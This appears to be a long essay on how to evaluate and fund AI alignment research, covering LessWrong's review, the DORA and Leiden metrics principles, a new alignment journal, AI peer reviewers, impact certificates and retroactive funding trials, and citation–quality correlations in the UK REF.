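| | 2023 posts | 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| Selected for "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 50 |

In the review for 2024, 363 people voted, but only 135 of them cast six or more votes. About 4% of the year's posts got both a review and a positive total. Those posts cover every topic on LessWrong, so even fewer are about alignment. Karma is therefore the only rating a typical alignment post will ever get. Karma and review results are both public, so anyone can check how well one predicts the other.

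The reviews are also usually less thorough than a referee's report. A post needs only one review to reach the final vote, and authors can review their own posts. In *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review*, the organisers extended the discussion phase because the leading posts hadn't had enough thorough evaluation, and they particularly wanted critical reviews.

The rules discourage some criticism. A critic who writes the first review of a post makes it eligible for the final vote, even though the critic wants the opposite. One user suggested that negative reviews shouldn't count towards eligibility. The rules also reward critics, because if a critical review earns at least 10 karma, the site can show a line from it wherever it features the winning post. This is why a leading post on AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, appears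 with a rebuttal.

Another user argued that the process selects the best posts, when a real test would look for posts that were once popular and turned out to be false or confused. In reply, someone suggested comparing the posts with the most karma to the review results. That would produce a list of candidates, but a person would still have to read each missing post to find out whether it was left out because it was wrong, because it was about a passing event, or because nobody remembered to nominate it.

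## The case for expert judgement, with numbers in support

Citation counts and karma pool the judgements of many people and let others assess research without reading it. Supporters of responsible metrics think someone competent should still read it, and that numbers may inform expert assessment but should not replace it. Most of these supporters work in or study universities, and they developed this position in response to hiring and funding committees that relied on a few crude indicators.

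Four documents set out this position. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) grew out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers in December 2012 and appeared the following May. In 2015, Hicks, Wouters and three co-authors published the Leiden Manifesto, a list of ten principles for evaluating research with numbers. *The Metric Tide*, the report of an independent review for England's university funding body, came out the same year. The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment followed in 2022 and led to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA).

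| Document | Rules out | Allows |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Using a journal's numbers to judge a paper or a person | Several measures for each paper, and credit for software and datasets |
| Leiden Manifesto | Letting indicators make the decision, or judging a person by one number | Several indicators, adjusted for field, as evidence for experts |
| *The Metric Tide* | Replacing expert assessment with numbers | Numbers based on good data that the people assessed can check |
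| CoARA agreement | "Inappropriate" uses of the impact factor and h-index | Numbers that support peer review |

None of the four bans citation counts. The CoARA agreement criticises the h-index by name, but it rules out only "inappropriate" uses, which leaves signatories plenty of room to keep using it.

*The Metric Tide* lists five dimensions of responsible metrics use. A library guide from the University of Newcastle describes robustness as using data with the best possible accuracy and scope, and humility as letting numbers support expert assessment without replacing it. Transparency means keeping the data and analysis open. Diversity means allowing for differences between fields, and reflexivity means watching for the side effects of one's own indicators. Robustness is a particular problem for alignment research because citation databases leave out most forum posts.

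### DORA's main target is the journal

DORA's one general recommendation is not to use journal-based numbers to measure the quality of individual articles, to assess a scientist's contributions, or to make hiring, promotion or funding decisions. This is narrower than a rejection of metrics in general, which is what DORA sounds like. *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (Cagan, 2013) reprints the recommendation with the other 17.

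The best-known journal-based number is the impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive in a year. According to DORA, it began as a tool to help librarians select journals. Suppose a journal publishes ten papers, and in one year one of them gets 91 citations and the other nine get one each. The average is 10, which is far from any paper's count, and a committee that relies on it gives all ten authors the same credit.

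DORA is much more favourable to numbers about individual papers. It recommends that publishers provide them and that researchers use a range of them in personal statements as evidence of impact. It also recommends that funders and universities consider datasets, software and influence on policy. An alignment researcher who lists citations for a paper and downloads for a tool is therefore following DORA's advice.

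One stricter recommendation is that committee members judge "scientific content rather than publication metrics". Read with the advice to applicants, this probably means that committees may look at the numbers as long as they base their decisions on the content.

DORA (2024) applied its principles to the h-index, citation counts and altmetrics, which count online attention such as mentions on social media. It asks assessors to be clear, transparent, specific, contextual and fair, rather than simply telling them whether to use a given indicator. In practice, DORA wants them to publish their rules for using numbers and make sure reviewers know them. The alignment funders that describe their selection methods mostly fall short of this, because they don't say whether or how reviewers may use such numbers.

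Since so much alignment work appears outside journals, the field could give up the impact factor without losing much. But people can still make the mistake of judging a paper or researcher by any other group average. A prestigious conference accepts some weak papers, and a reviewer makes this mistake by thinking better of a MATS fellow because of the programme's h-index.

### Applying the Leiden principles to one applicant

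Suppose a funder wants to improve how companies monitor their AI agents. An invented applicant sends in this record:

| Work | Number | What a careful reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post introducing AI control | 310 karma | Clear, but mostly summarises other people's ideas |
| Forum post on a failed replication | 25 karma | Exposes an error in a method that several monitoring teams use |
| Tool for searching agents' logs | 60 stars | Two companies run it every day |
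| Benchmark paper with 14 authors | 140 citations | The applicant ran one of the experiments |
| Theory paper with no co-authors | 6 citations | The proof is correct but needs strong assumptions |

The applicant's h-index is 2, the highest possible for someone with two papers. It ignores the tool and the posts.

Hicks and Wouters want assessors to state their goals at the start and choose indicators that clearly relate to those goals. For this funder, the tool and the failed replication matter most, although the tool has only 60 stars and the replication has much less karma than the introduction. A funder of alignment theory would start with the theory paper and might not care about the tool.

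Another principle is to allow for differences between fields. The Leiden Manifesto recommends percentiles, which show where a paper ranks in its field. Six citations might put the theory paper in the top 10% of its field, while 140 might put the benchmark only in the top 20%. Percentiles are also less sensitive to a single highly cited paper. If the benchmark had 1,400 citations, its field-normalised count would be ten times as high, but its percentile could rise by at most 20 points. Percentiles and field-normalised counts both depend on how the assessor defines the field.

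The manifesto puts reading an individual researcher's work ahead of any indicator. It points out that an h-index tends to rise with age even if the person publishes nothing new. The index also depends on the database, since some computer scientists have an h-index of about 10 in Web of Science and 20 to 30 in Google Scholar. A more basic problem is that no citation count would show that our applicant ran only one experiment for the benchmark paper. A statement of each author's contribution would show this, and DORA encourages publishers to promote such statements.

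The assessor should also consider how future applicants will respond. If researchers learn that the funder favours high karma, they have a reason to write more introductions and fewer replications. Hicks and Wouters give an example from Australia, which in the 1990s funded universities largely by the number of papers they published. By 2000, a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars in funding. Researchers published more papers, but in less cited journals. The manifesto recommends using several indicators because a single one is easier to game.

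We designed this example to make the numbers conflict with the reading, so it isn't evidence of how often they conflict in real applications. But it does illustrate what a funder could miss by sorting applicants by h-index or karma.

The principles are harder to follow when there are many applicants. At three hours each, reading the work of MATS's 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 would take 6,600 hours, or more than three years for one person working full time. The manifesto says assessors should not leave decisions to the numbers, even when they compare many researchers, but it doesn't explain how to make a shortlist. An h-index cut-off of 3 would break the rule, since it would eliminate our applicant before anyone had read the replication. A faster alternative is to ask each applicant for one piece of work and spend half an hour on it, which would take 1,100 hours in total.

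### What happens after people sign

More than 25,000 individuals and organisations have signed DORA. DORA also publishes 22 case studies of institutions that are changing how they assess research, and a catalogue of over 200 criteria and standards for hiring, promotion and tenure from more than 20 countries. The catalogue is useful to anyone who wants to write better rules, but a committee can adopt new criteria and still choose the same people. We also can't infer what a typical signatory does from case studies picked to demonstrate good practice.

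A signatory can also comply without changing much. The Company of Biologists, a publisher whose representatives attended the 2012 meeting, fully supported the declaration. Cagan announced in an editorial for one of its journals that all five would provide their impact factors alongside other journal-based numbers, ask for author contribution statements, and place no limit on the number of references. Providing impact factors this way is consistent with DORA, which recommends that publishers ideally stop promoting the impact factor but accepts presenting it with other measures.

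In 2021, Utrecht University in the Netherlands announced that it would drop the impact factor from its hiring and promotion decisions. A group of Dutch academics objected in an open letter, fearing that assessment would become more arbitrary.

If committees replace the impact factor with personal impressions, well-connected candidates may do better than before. A journal's impact factor is public and the same for every candidate who publishes there, but a committee's opinion of someone's leadership or vision depends on who is on the committee, and a rejected candidate can't easily dispute it. Experts often disagree even about a single paper.

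The argument for dropping the impact factor is that a rule can be consistent without being accurate. Giving ten authors the same credit when one's paper has 91 citations and another's has one is predictably unfair. Using the impact factor also affects what people work on and when they publish. Hicks and Wouters complain that supervisors everywhere ask PhD students to publish in high-impact journals before the students are ready.

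The critics' concern supports clear criteria more than it supports the impact factor. A university can tell candidates in advance what it will assess, have several people score each application separately, and require written reasons. It can also use field-normalised citation counts for the candidate's own papers to question a surprisingly high or low score. The Leiden Manifesto supports this, because numbers can help correct bias in peer review.

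Alignment funders should probably worry more about experts' personal bias than a large university does, because the field is small and an expert qualified to judge an applicant may well have worked with them or argued with them online. Metrics from outside the group are most useful when nearly all the experts know each other, but karma is a poor choice because the same people may have cast many of the votes.

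### A journal that publishes its reviewers' opinions

Expert judgement also takes a lot of experts' time because so little of it gets reused. Two or three referees may spend days on a paper, and readers learn only that the journal accepted it. A funder who wants to know the paper's weaknesses has to pay someone to find them again.

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, is an attempt to solve this problem for alignment research. Each paper it accepts will appear with a reviewer's short account of its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The founders first called this a "reviewer abstract", but the term on the journal's website is now "review summary". Reviewers will be paid, and the journal plans to publish their names by default once it accepts a paper.

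The founders tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on mathematical approaches to alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. The cost was about $850 a paper, for an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each plus the abstract.

The abstracts contain information that a citation count can't convey. One reviewer described a paper on randomly initialised neural networks as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Another explained that a paper on decision theory relied on strong assumptions, and that its framework suited one family of theories better than rival ones. These remarks can help a reader decide whether a paper is relevant to a particular project.

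The founders had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict. Initial reviews arrived promptly, while replies after the conference were slower. It's hard to say whether the money helped, because the conference deadlines also gave reviewers a reason to hurry and there was no unpaid group for comparison. When the founders described the trial, they hadn't yet issued the payments or surveyed the reviewers. ODYSSEY shows that reviewers can produce useful abstracts at a modest price, but it doesn't show that paying them makes reviews better.

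The journal plans to spend more, about $3,000 a paper on average. One proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the reviewer finishes ahead of a four-week deadline. Writing the abstract earns another $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. For comparison, the founders estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

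They also list several ways payment could go wrong. Editors might favour friends, reviewers might dispute the editor's ratings of their work, and other academics might see the scheme as a way to pocket philanthropic money. Most reviewers at government bodies such as UK AISI couldn't accept payment, though they could have it donated to a charity.

The abstracts are also limited as evidence, because rejected papers don't get one. Authors who can't agree with the editor and reviewers on the wording can also withdraw the paper, in which case nothing is published. Funders will therefore find detailed opinions only of work that passed review, although the journal publicly lists papers under review, so an attentive reader could notice which ones never appeared.

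Under the Alignment Journal's published criteria, reviewers assess whether a paper's claims are correct, whether it improves our understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. These criteria cover soundness and usefulness to other researchers fairly well. They don't require reviewers to estimate how much a paper will reduce the risks from AI.

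The scope is also narrow. Editors reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, as well as tests of model capabilities that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. Of the invented applicant's five works, probably only the theory paper would qualify, but the funder in that example cared much more about the tool and the replication.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in a post titled *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open to everyone from 22 October 2026. At that point, the journal listed no published papers and four under review. The four included a proof about when a panel of misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve another agent's actions, and a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Reviewers had filled three of the nine reviewing places for these papers.

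If the Alignment Journal succeeds, publication in it will become a tempting proxy for research quality. The founders want to make the best alignment research easier for outsiders and funders to recognise, and they plan awards such as paper of the year. Under DORA, funders would have to judge the paper rather than the journal it appeared in. The review summaries make this easier, since a funder can read one in a few minutes.

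### AI reviewers

Much of the argument for counting citations depends on expert time being scarce, and AI models can now review papers cheaply. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where a model reviewed all 22,977 papers that went to full review. The trial took less than 24 hours and cost under a dollar a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine aspects of quality, with a particularly large lead in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

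Newer models do better. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better by every measure King and Worthington could construct.

This weakens the case for relying on human experts, but it may strengthen the case for judging research by reading it rather than by metrics. A funder could have a model review five works by each of 2,200 applicants for about $11,000, at a dollar per review. Hicks and Wouters warned against any "black-box evaluation machine", and a model that returned only a score would be one. A written review is easier to challenge, because an applicant or a human expert can check whether the error it describes is in the paper.

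The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely while holding them responsible for what they submit. It expects to show reviewers its own AI report only after they have written theirs, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion.

A funder needs to know how good a project is as well as what is wrong with it, and there is less evidence about how well models rate overall quality. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, compared human and AI ratings on about 33 to 45 evaluations. The ratings of the strongest models it tested agreed with human ratings roughly as well as human ratings agreed with each other, but the small sample makes these estimates very uncertain.

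## The case for paying after results are known: impact certificates and retroactive funding

Supporters of retroactive funding want funders to pay for work after its results are known, because even a reviewer who reads an applicant's past work carefully has to guess whether the next project will succeed. Their main argument, which Owocki (2026) credits in *Retroactive Funding* to Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, is that it is easier to agree on which finished work has helped than to forecast which future work will. If a funder credibly promises to pay for good results later, investors have a reason to look for promising projects now, and they lose money when they choose badly.

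Like retroactive funding, LessWrong's Annual Review delays judgement, but it decides which posts to recognise rather than whom to pay. Scene Wiki's *Paul Christiano*, a page in an unofficial archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a count of at least five independent inventions of retroactive funding. They include a New Zealand economist's social impact bonds in 1988 and the "certificates of impact" that alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014.

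### What an investor would pay

An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a piece of work. According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, whoever did the work can sell the certificate, and the buyer can then claim credit for the impact. When Ben Kuhn sold half the credit for a blog post, he told readers in *Explaining impact purchases* to consider the post only half as much of a good deed as they had before.

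In Christiano's scheme, buyers should pay as much for a certificate as they would pay to make the same thing happen. Owners can divide certificates, so a team can split the credit as founders split shares in a company. A research group could also employ people in exchange for some of their certificates, then sell those certificates to philanthropists, who would no longer have to predict what the group will produce.

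Suppose a researcher needs $12,000 to check whether a popular method for monitoring AI agents works. A fund has promised to look at the results in two years and pay what they are worth to it. An investor expects the following:

| Outcome | Probability | Payment by the fund |
|---|---|---|
| The check exposes a serious flaw, and companies fix it | 20% | $100,000 |
| A few teams find the results useful | 30% | $20,000 |
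| Nothing useful comes of it | 50% | $0 |

The expected payment is 0.2 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $20,000 = $26,000. If the investor wants a return of 10% a year, $26,000 in two years is worth about $21,500 today. The investor also sees a 20% chance that the fund will close or change its priorities before then, which brings the price down to about $17,200. As a formula,

$$\text{price today} = \frac{q\sum_i p_i v_i}{(1+r)^t},$$

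where each outcome has probability $p_i$ and payment $v_i$, $q$ is the chance that the fund keeps its promise, $r$ is the yearly return and $t$ is the number of years.

The researcher can raise the $12,000 by selling 70% of the certificate to an investor. If the check exposes a serious flaw and the fund pays, the investor receives $70,000 and the researcher $30,000. If nothing useful comes of it, the investor loses the $12,000.

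A second investor, who thinks the chance of finding a serious flaw is only 10%, would value the whole certificate at about $10,600 and turn the offer down. Over many projects, investors who predict well should end up with more money to invest, and those who predict badly should run out. The fund therefore doesn't need to identify the good predictors in advance.

But the fund pays what the work is worth, which may be far more than it cost. It would pay $26,000 on average for a project that it could have funded for $12,000 if it had trusted its own judgement. Christiano recognized that people with unusually cheap ways to do good would gain at the funders' expense, and that some of them would have done the work anyway. He guessed that many cheap opportunities go unused, and that getting people to take them matters more than the overpayment.

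### The Impact Purchase

Christiano soon tried the idea with Katja Grace, who also works on AI risk. They promised in *USD10k of experimental EA funding* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) to spend $10,000 that year on completed projects, in ten rounds of $1,000. Sellers had to state the smallest sum they would accept to undo the good they had done. An auction then combined these asking prices with the buyers' estimates of each project's value.

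The first round drew eight submissions, and the buyers bought parts of two. They paid $600 for half of Kuhn's post on whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of the work of organising parties to celebrate the end of a popular online novel.

*Impact purchase first round results* (2015) shows how they valued Kuhn's post. They estimated that groups they knew of raised about $500,000 a year through donation matching, and that a full understanding of the subject would add $6,000 a year. They judged the post to be a thirtieth of a full understanding and counted its effects for three years:

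$$\frac{\$6{,}000 \times 3}{30} = \$600.$$

Although the post already existed, valuing it was still mostly guesswork. The buyers paid at a rate of $1,200 for the whole post, twice their estimate, and explained that the estimates were only for comparing projects with each other. They didn't evaluate three of the other submissions. Two were too hard to separate from other people's work, and the buyers couldn't tell how much good the third, mentoring, had done.

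The submission closest to alignment research was a chapter of a doctoral thesis about the complexity of human values. *Impact purchase round 3* reports that Christiano and Grace found the chapter very hard to evaluate, were sceptical of its content and didn't attempt a detailed estimate. Another potential buyer, who thought it was quite valuable, asked how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, would need to write something similar, how the chapter compared with the institute's usual output, and what its researchers cost. That is a sensible way to estimate the cost of replacing the chapter, but it doesn't show whether anyone needed the chapter.

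The buyers also used popularity metrics. To value a post about finding a job, they looked at its upvotes on LessWrong and contacted a handful of people who might have benefited. They checked their estimate for Kuhn's post against its readership.

Prices varied a lot even for the same work. In the third round, Christiano and Grace paid $1,700 for a seventieth of the credit for starting an effective altruism group in Melbourne, which valued all the credit at $119,000. Another buyer in that round paid $200 for 0.4%, which valued it at $50,000.

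By December the project had spent only half its budget. Christiano and Grace had designed the auction to reward honest asking prices, but it was much more burdensome for everyone, so they switched to haggling. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) promised evaluations that would be "unapologetically arbitrary, rough, and biased". With so little money at stake, careful evaluation wasn't worth the time, so the trial is weak evidence about what a large fund could do. Christiano and Grace expected evaluation to get easier as they accumulated similar projects with known prices.

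### Optimism's judges needed a measure

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has spent far more. Starting in 2021, it paid developers and others whose finished work had benefited the network or Ethereum in general. After the first round, it paid in its own token, OP.

| Round | Judges who voted | Recipients | Total paid | What the judges voted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | 22 | 58 | $1 million | Projects |
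| 2 (2023) | 69 | 195 | 10 million OP | Projects |
| 3 (2023–24) | 145 | 501 | 30 million OP | Projects |
| 4 (2024) | 108 | – | 10 million OP | Usage metrics |

In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, Buterin (2021) thought Optimism's winners were somewhat better than those of a funding round open to the general public, though he called this opinion "highly subjective". He suggested that the 22 judges may have been more skilled than the public, or that finished work may be easier to judge. His comparison can't separate these explanations, and only the second would be evidence for retroactive funding.

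He also noticed that almost none of the judges could evaluate a Chinese website that explained Ethereum. They would have needed to read Chinese, know the local community and understand what beginners find difficult. Adding judges from more places would help, but only a few of them would understand any one project. An alignment fund would face the same problem with a long proof in decision theory, because seeing that the proof is finished doesn't help a judge who can't follow it.

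Optimism's third round grew too large for its judges. Optimism received 1,594 applications and excluded 967, many of them spam. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) puts the final number of candidates at 643. Judges spent an average of 16 hours on voting, or about a minute and a half per candidate if they had looked at all of them. Projects needed votes from at least 17 judges to receive anything, so applicants wrote to judges asking for support. In a small poll, judges reported getting more than 15 such messages each, and one participant said the process felt "a bit like a popularity contest".

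The payments also varied surprisingly little, with a recipient in the top 1% getting only about six times as much as the median recipient. That difference would be a poor incentive to attempt the best projects if they were hundreds of times as useful as typical ones.

Optimism therefore had judges vote on metrics in the fourth round. They chose from 16 measures of how much people used a project and set the weight of each. Open Source Observer, which prepared the data, reports in *RF4 ballot box* that 94 of 108 ballots used transaction fees, which received 31% of the total weight. Average voting time fell to two hours. The median project received 13,000 OP, down from 45,000, while the top fifth of applicants received around 70% of the money.

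Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that 71% of the judges surveyed considered the metrics more accurate than reviewing individual projects. This measures satisfaction, since nobody had an independent record of which projects were most useful. Some judges chose a logarithmic scale without understanding how it would change the payments. Others worried that developers could game simple metrics, and many wanted more human judgement. Most ballots included a bonus for open-source software, but an outside audit found problems with 20 of the 94 projects that qualified for the bonus.

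In 2025, Optimism asked voters to choose between algorithms that would calculate the payments. According to Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*, many voters picked the algorithm under which their favourite projects did best, which brought back many of the problems with voting on projects. Optimism then stopped asking voters to choose and left the algorithms to Open Source Observer.

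Open Source Observer's *Impact of Retro Funding* found that funded projects gained developers after the third round, even compared with 852 projects that had never received this funding. But applicants and judges had both selected projects that already looked successful, so these might have grown faster than the others even without the money.

Blockchains record every transaction, so Optimism at least had detailed data on use. The closest equivalents for alignment research are citations, karma, downloads and GitHub stars. If the judges of a retroactive alignment fund got tired of reading, they would probably rely on these metrics, and the fund would inherit their flaws. The fund would have the advantage of a few more years of data than an ordinary grantmaker, but it would still underpay work that other researchers take longer to notice.

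### Manifund's investors

Optimism tested the final payment but had no market where investors could buy shares in projects in advance. Manifund, a philanthropic start-up, built one. Its first trial, in 2023, was for forecasting projects. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, promised at least $20,000 for successful work, and investors funded 18 projects. Six months later, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and Alexander offered to pay the median of their estimates.

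Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that investors spent $33,220, while the judges' valuations totaled $21,125. Alexander and Manifund then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total to about $31,000. Even so, only three of the 18 projects made money for their investors. The biggest success was a set of university workshops on rationality and effective altruism, in which one person bought all the equity for $300 and got back $7,500.

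Alexander was more worried that the investors hadn't predicted what the judges wanted. The project with the most investment received $8,000 to subsidise betting on a prediction market, and the judges saw little point in it. Nobody invested in a news site based on forecasts, which its founder had valued at $20,000. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. In an ordinary grant round, he could have asked for what it cost to build. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, while Manifund suggested 6 in a reply on Astral Codex Ten.

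One of the 18 projects used hypercerts, which are impact certificates recorded on a blockchain. Devansh Mehta was building a market where people could fund investigative journalism in India and sell certificates for its impact. Four judges recommended fairly low payments because the project was unfinished and they doubted its design, while the fifth recommended $50,000. The price was set at the median, $1,000, so the one high recommendation had no effect on it.

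Alexander thought this was a failure of the trial, since the judges had to predict how the project would turn out, which retroactive funding is supposed to avoid. He offered to let Mehta and his main investor keep the certificates and sell them after the project ended, for up to $10,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Any fund that judges projects on a fixed date will have this problem with long ones, and a lot of alignment research takes longer than six months.

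A larger market in 2024 was for projects that Alexander had turned down for ordinary grants. He had given $1.35 million to 33 projects, and investors put about $50,000 into 12 of the rest. Manifund (2024) admits that most of the obviously good projects had already got grants. The market was also short of investors, so Manifund gave 24 people $500 each of a donor's money to invest, plus another $5,000 to one of them, for a total of $17,000. These people could only donate their profits, so they had less reason to be careful, though Manifund was pleased with the quality of their comments.

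In a separate market, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024, Manifund paid $16,000 for 12 projects that benefited users of Manifold, a prediction market. The best of these had raised no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

These markets only occasionally involved AI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, ran an essay contest about the future of AI. Manifund offered certificates for the essays, but few authors used them and none of the winners did. The 2024 market listed AI alignment projects among many others. Manifund also planned to host a challenge with $45,000 in prizes for research on how the language model Mixtral works. A prize like this pays for results without investors or certificates, but only researchers who can afford to work unpaid can enter.

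### Who pays first, and who pays last

Researchers need income before their results are known. Investors are supposed to provide it, but Manifund's trials suggest that they are hard to find for small projects, even when someone has promised to buy the results. In *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), Christiano and Grace acknowledged that projects often need a large funder's prediction to get started. They suggested that successful small projects could grow gradually, or that the people doing the work could finance it themselves along with interested philanthropists. These arrangements all favour people who already have savings, a reputation or wealthy contacts.

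Buterin discusses a developer who must choose between a secure job and unpaid work for the public good. The developer has a 50% chance of a retroactive reward and a 30% chance of succeeding in some other way. If the two are independent, the chance of getting neither is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. If judges prefer people who haven't succeeded elsewhere, so that nobody gets both, that chance falls to 20%. Most people would find the second arrangement much less frightening. But judges would have to investigate everyone's finances, and applicants would have a reason to hide their money. Buterin favours giving a little priority to need but thinks judges should look mainly at a project's effects.

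More frequent payments help too. Optimism moved from yearly to monthly rewards in 2025 and found that developers strongly preferred monthly ones. A fund that pays every month has to judge work on very recent results, which suits software with thousands of users better than theoretical research.

It's also uncertain whether anyone will pay at the end. The investor in the example above put the chance at 80%. At 40%, the certificate would be worth about $8,600, so the researcher couldn't raise $12,000 even by selling all of it.

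Optimism shows the risk of working in the hope of retroactive funding. It had reserved about 775 million OP for such funding, more than 25 times what it paid in its largest round. In January 2026, Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would stop for at least 12 months and that the foundation behind the network would propose other uses for some or all of the reserve. In June, Optimism's *Governance Update #12* announced an indefinite pause for the Citizens' House, the body whose members had voted on the funding. Optimism had decided to concentrate on business customers. That decision doesn't show that the judges had chosen badly, but it meant that a developer who had worked for two years in the hope of a reward could go unpaid.

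Alignment funders are not much more permanent. Manifund named five final buyers for the 2024 market, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They agreed to treat a finished project like a proposal with a 100% chance of success, and to pay in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure the year after. A funder could reassure investors by handing the money to a third party at the start, but it could not then use that money for anything more urgent.

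In *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund concedes that small trials haven't proved the value of these markets, because coordination takes too much effort when the sums are small. It still considers markets the best known way to coordinate large-scale philanthropy. In the meantime, it suggests that founders of charitable projects set up ordinary companies. Small funders could buy shares, and a large funder could later pay the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price. Company law already defines ownership, so nobody would have to learn how certificates work.

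Unlike certificates, however, shares also gain value when a company earns money from customers, so investors could profit from a company whose safety research is poor. And much alignment research happens inside non-profits, which can't sell shares.

A commenter on the same retrospective objected that most of the work a market pays for would have happened anyway, and that a payment nobody can count on isn't much of an incentive. The commenter suggested three remedies:

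- limit a market to the graduates of one fellowship
- give the most successful grantees extra money to use as they like
- let applicants request generous payment for work they have already done.

Manifund replied mostly favourably. It thought that a narrow market would start to resemble a prize, and that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was already doing something like the second remedy by making large grants to organisations such as Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Manifund itself hadn't made any very large retroactive grants. The second and third remedies seem the most practical for alignment, because they reward results without requiring a market. But under the retrospective's proposal, the organisations' early funders would also get their money back, which a grant to the organisation wouldn't achieve.

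### Projects that could do harm

The price of a certificate can't fall below zero, since an owner can always throw it away. This matters for projects that might do harm. Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing 100 units of good and 200 units of harm, and that a fund pays one dollar per unit of good:

$$\text{expected value to the world} = 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-200) = -50,$$

$$\text{expected payment} = 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = +50.$$

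A philanthropist who understood the risks would refuse to fund this project, but a profit-seeking investor with the same beliefs would pay up to $50 for the certificate, if we ignore the delay before any payout. One willing investor is also enough, so a project that 20 people consider too dangerous can still go ahead.

Alignment research risks doing harm whenever a technique might also speed up AI development. The harm may appear later than the benefit, and a retroactive fund would then pay in full for a project that turns out to have been a mistake.

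One remedy is to make investors pay a deposit, which they lose if the project does harm. With a deposit of $40, the investor in the example still expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $40 = $30. The deposit must exceed $100 before the investment loses money on average, and must be $200 to match the full harm. For a project that could contribute to a catastrophe, no deposit would be large enough. Deposits would also drive away small investors, and Manifund had too few investors even without requiring deposits.

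A fund could instead refuse to buy certificates from any project that was a bad bet when it started, however well it turned out. Investors who expected the fund to apply this rule would value the certificate in the example at zero. But the judges would have to work out what people could have known at the start, and a success tends to look more predictable afterwards than it was. They would also have to do some of the forecasting the fund had hoped to leave to investors.

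Letting people bet against a project can correct investors' excessive optimism about what the fund will pay, but its usefulness is limited. When Manifund added an automated trading system to one of its markets, prices were too high, and it thought this might be because users couldn't bet against projects they didn't already own a share of. But in the example, $50 accurately predicts the average payment, so someone who bet against the certificate at that price would have nothing to gain.

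The simplest protection is to have someone review projects before they can raise money and reject those that could do serious harm. This brings back a gatekeeper who has to make predictions, but the job is narrower than an ordinary grantmaker's. A reviewer who can't tell which of 50 alignment projects will be most useful may still recognise the two that are too dangerous to attempt.

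## How closely citations agree with expert judgements of quality

People who reward finished research or hire based on past work often assume that well-cited papers are usually good. Researchers have tested this by comparing citation counts with expert ratings of the same papers. The largest comparisons use the UK's national research assessments, which cover every academic subject. The comparisons closest to alignment use reviews from machine learning conferences.

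### The UK assessments

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a periodic assessment of research at British universities. In the 2021 round, more than 1,000 experts in 34 subject panels scored 185,594 pieces of work, mostly journal articles, for originality, significance and rigour. Two experts scored each piece separately, agreed on a score and then discussed it with their panel. The scale runs from one star for nationally recognised work to four stars for "world-leading" work. Universities receive about £2 billion of funding a year based on the scores, so the panels had good reason to be careful. But each expert had to score about 370 pieces in about a year, which left little time for each piece.

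Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared the provisional scores of 87,739 articles with their field-normalised citation counts. They took logarithms of the counts first, so that a few very high counts wouldn't dominate the averages. The Spearman correlation was positive in all 34 subjects, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57, though they summarise the range as 0.1 to 0.5.

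Medicine, biology, physics and chemistry had the highest correlations, and the arts and humanities had the lowest. The article shows the computer science result only on a chart. The closest subject to computer science with a printed figure is mathematics, at 0.35. That is slightly weaker than the 0.4 in our earlier example, where using a metric to pick 100 papers out of 1,000 found about 27 of the best 100.

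Very high citation counts didn't guarantee very high scores. Thelwall and colleagues looked at the 25 most cited articles in each subject and found no subject where all 25 got four stars ("world-leading"). In seven subjects nearly all did, but in most subjects an article near the top of the citation ranking was more likely than not to score lower.

Universities submitted what they considered their best work, and only about 1% of the articles got one star, which probably makes these correlations lower than they would be for everything researchers publish. But 11 of the panels could look at citation data when two experts disagreed, which would raise the correlations.

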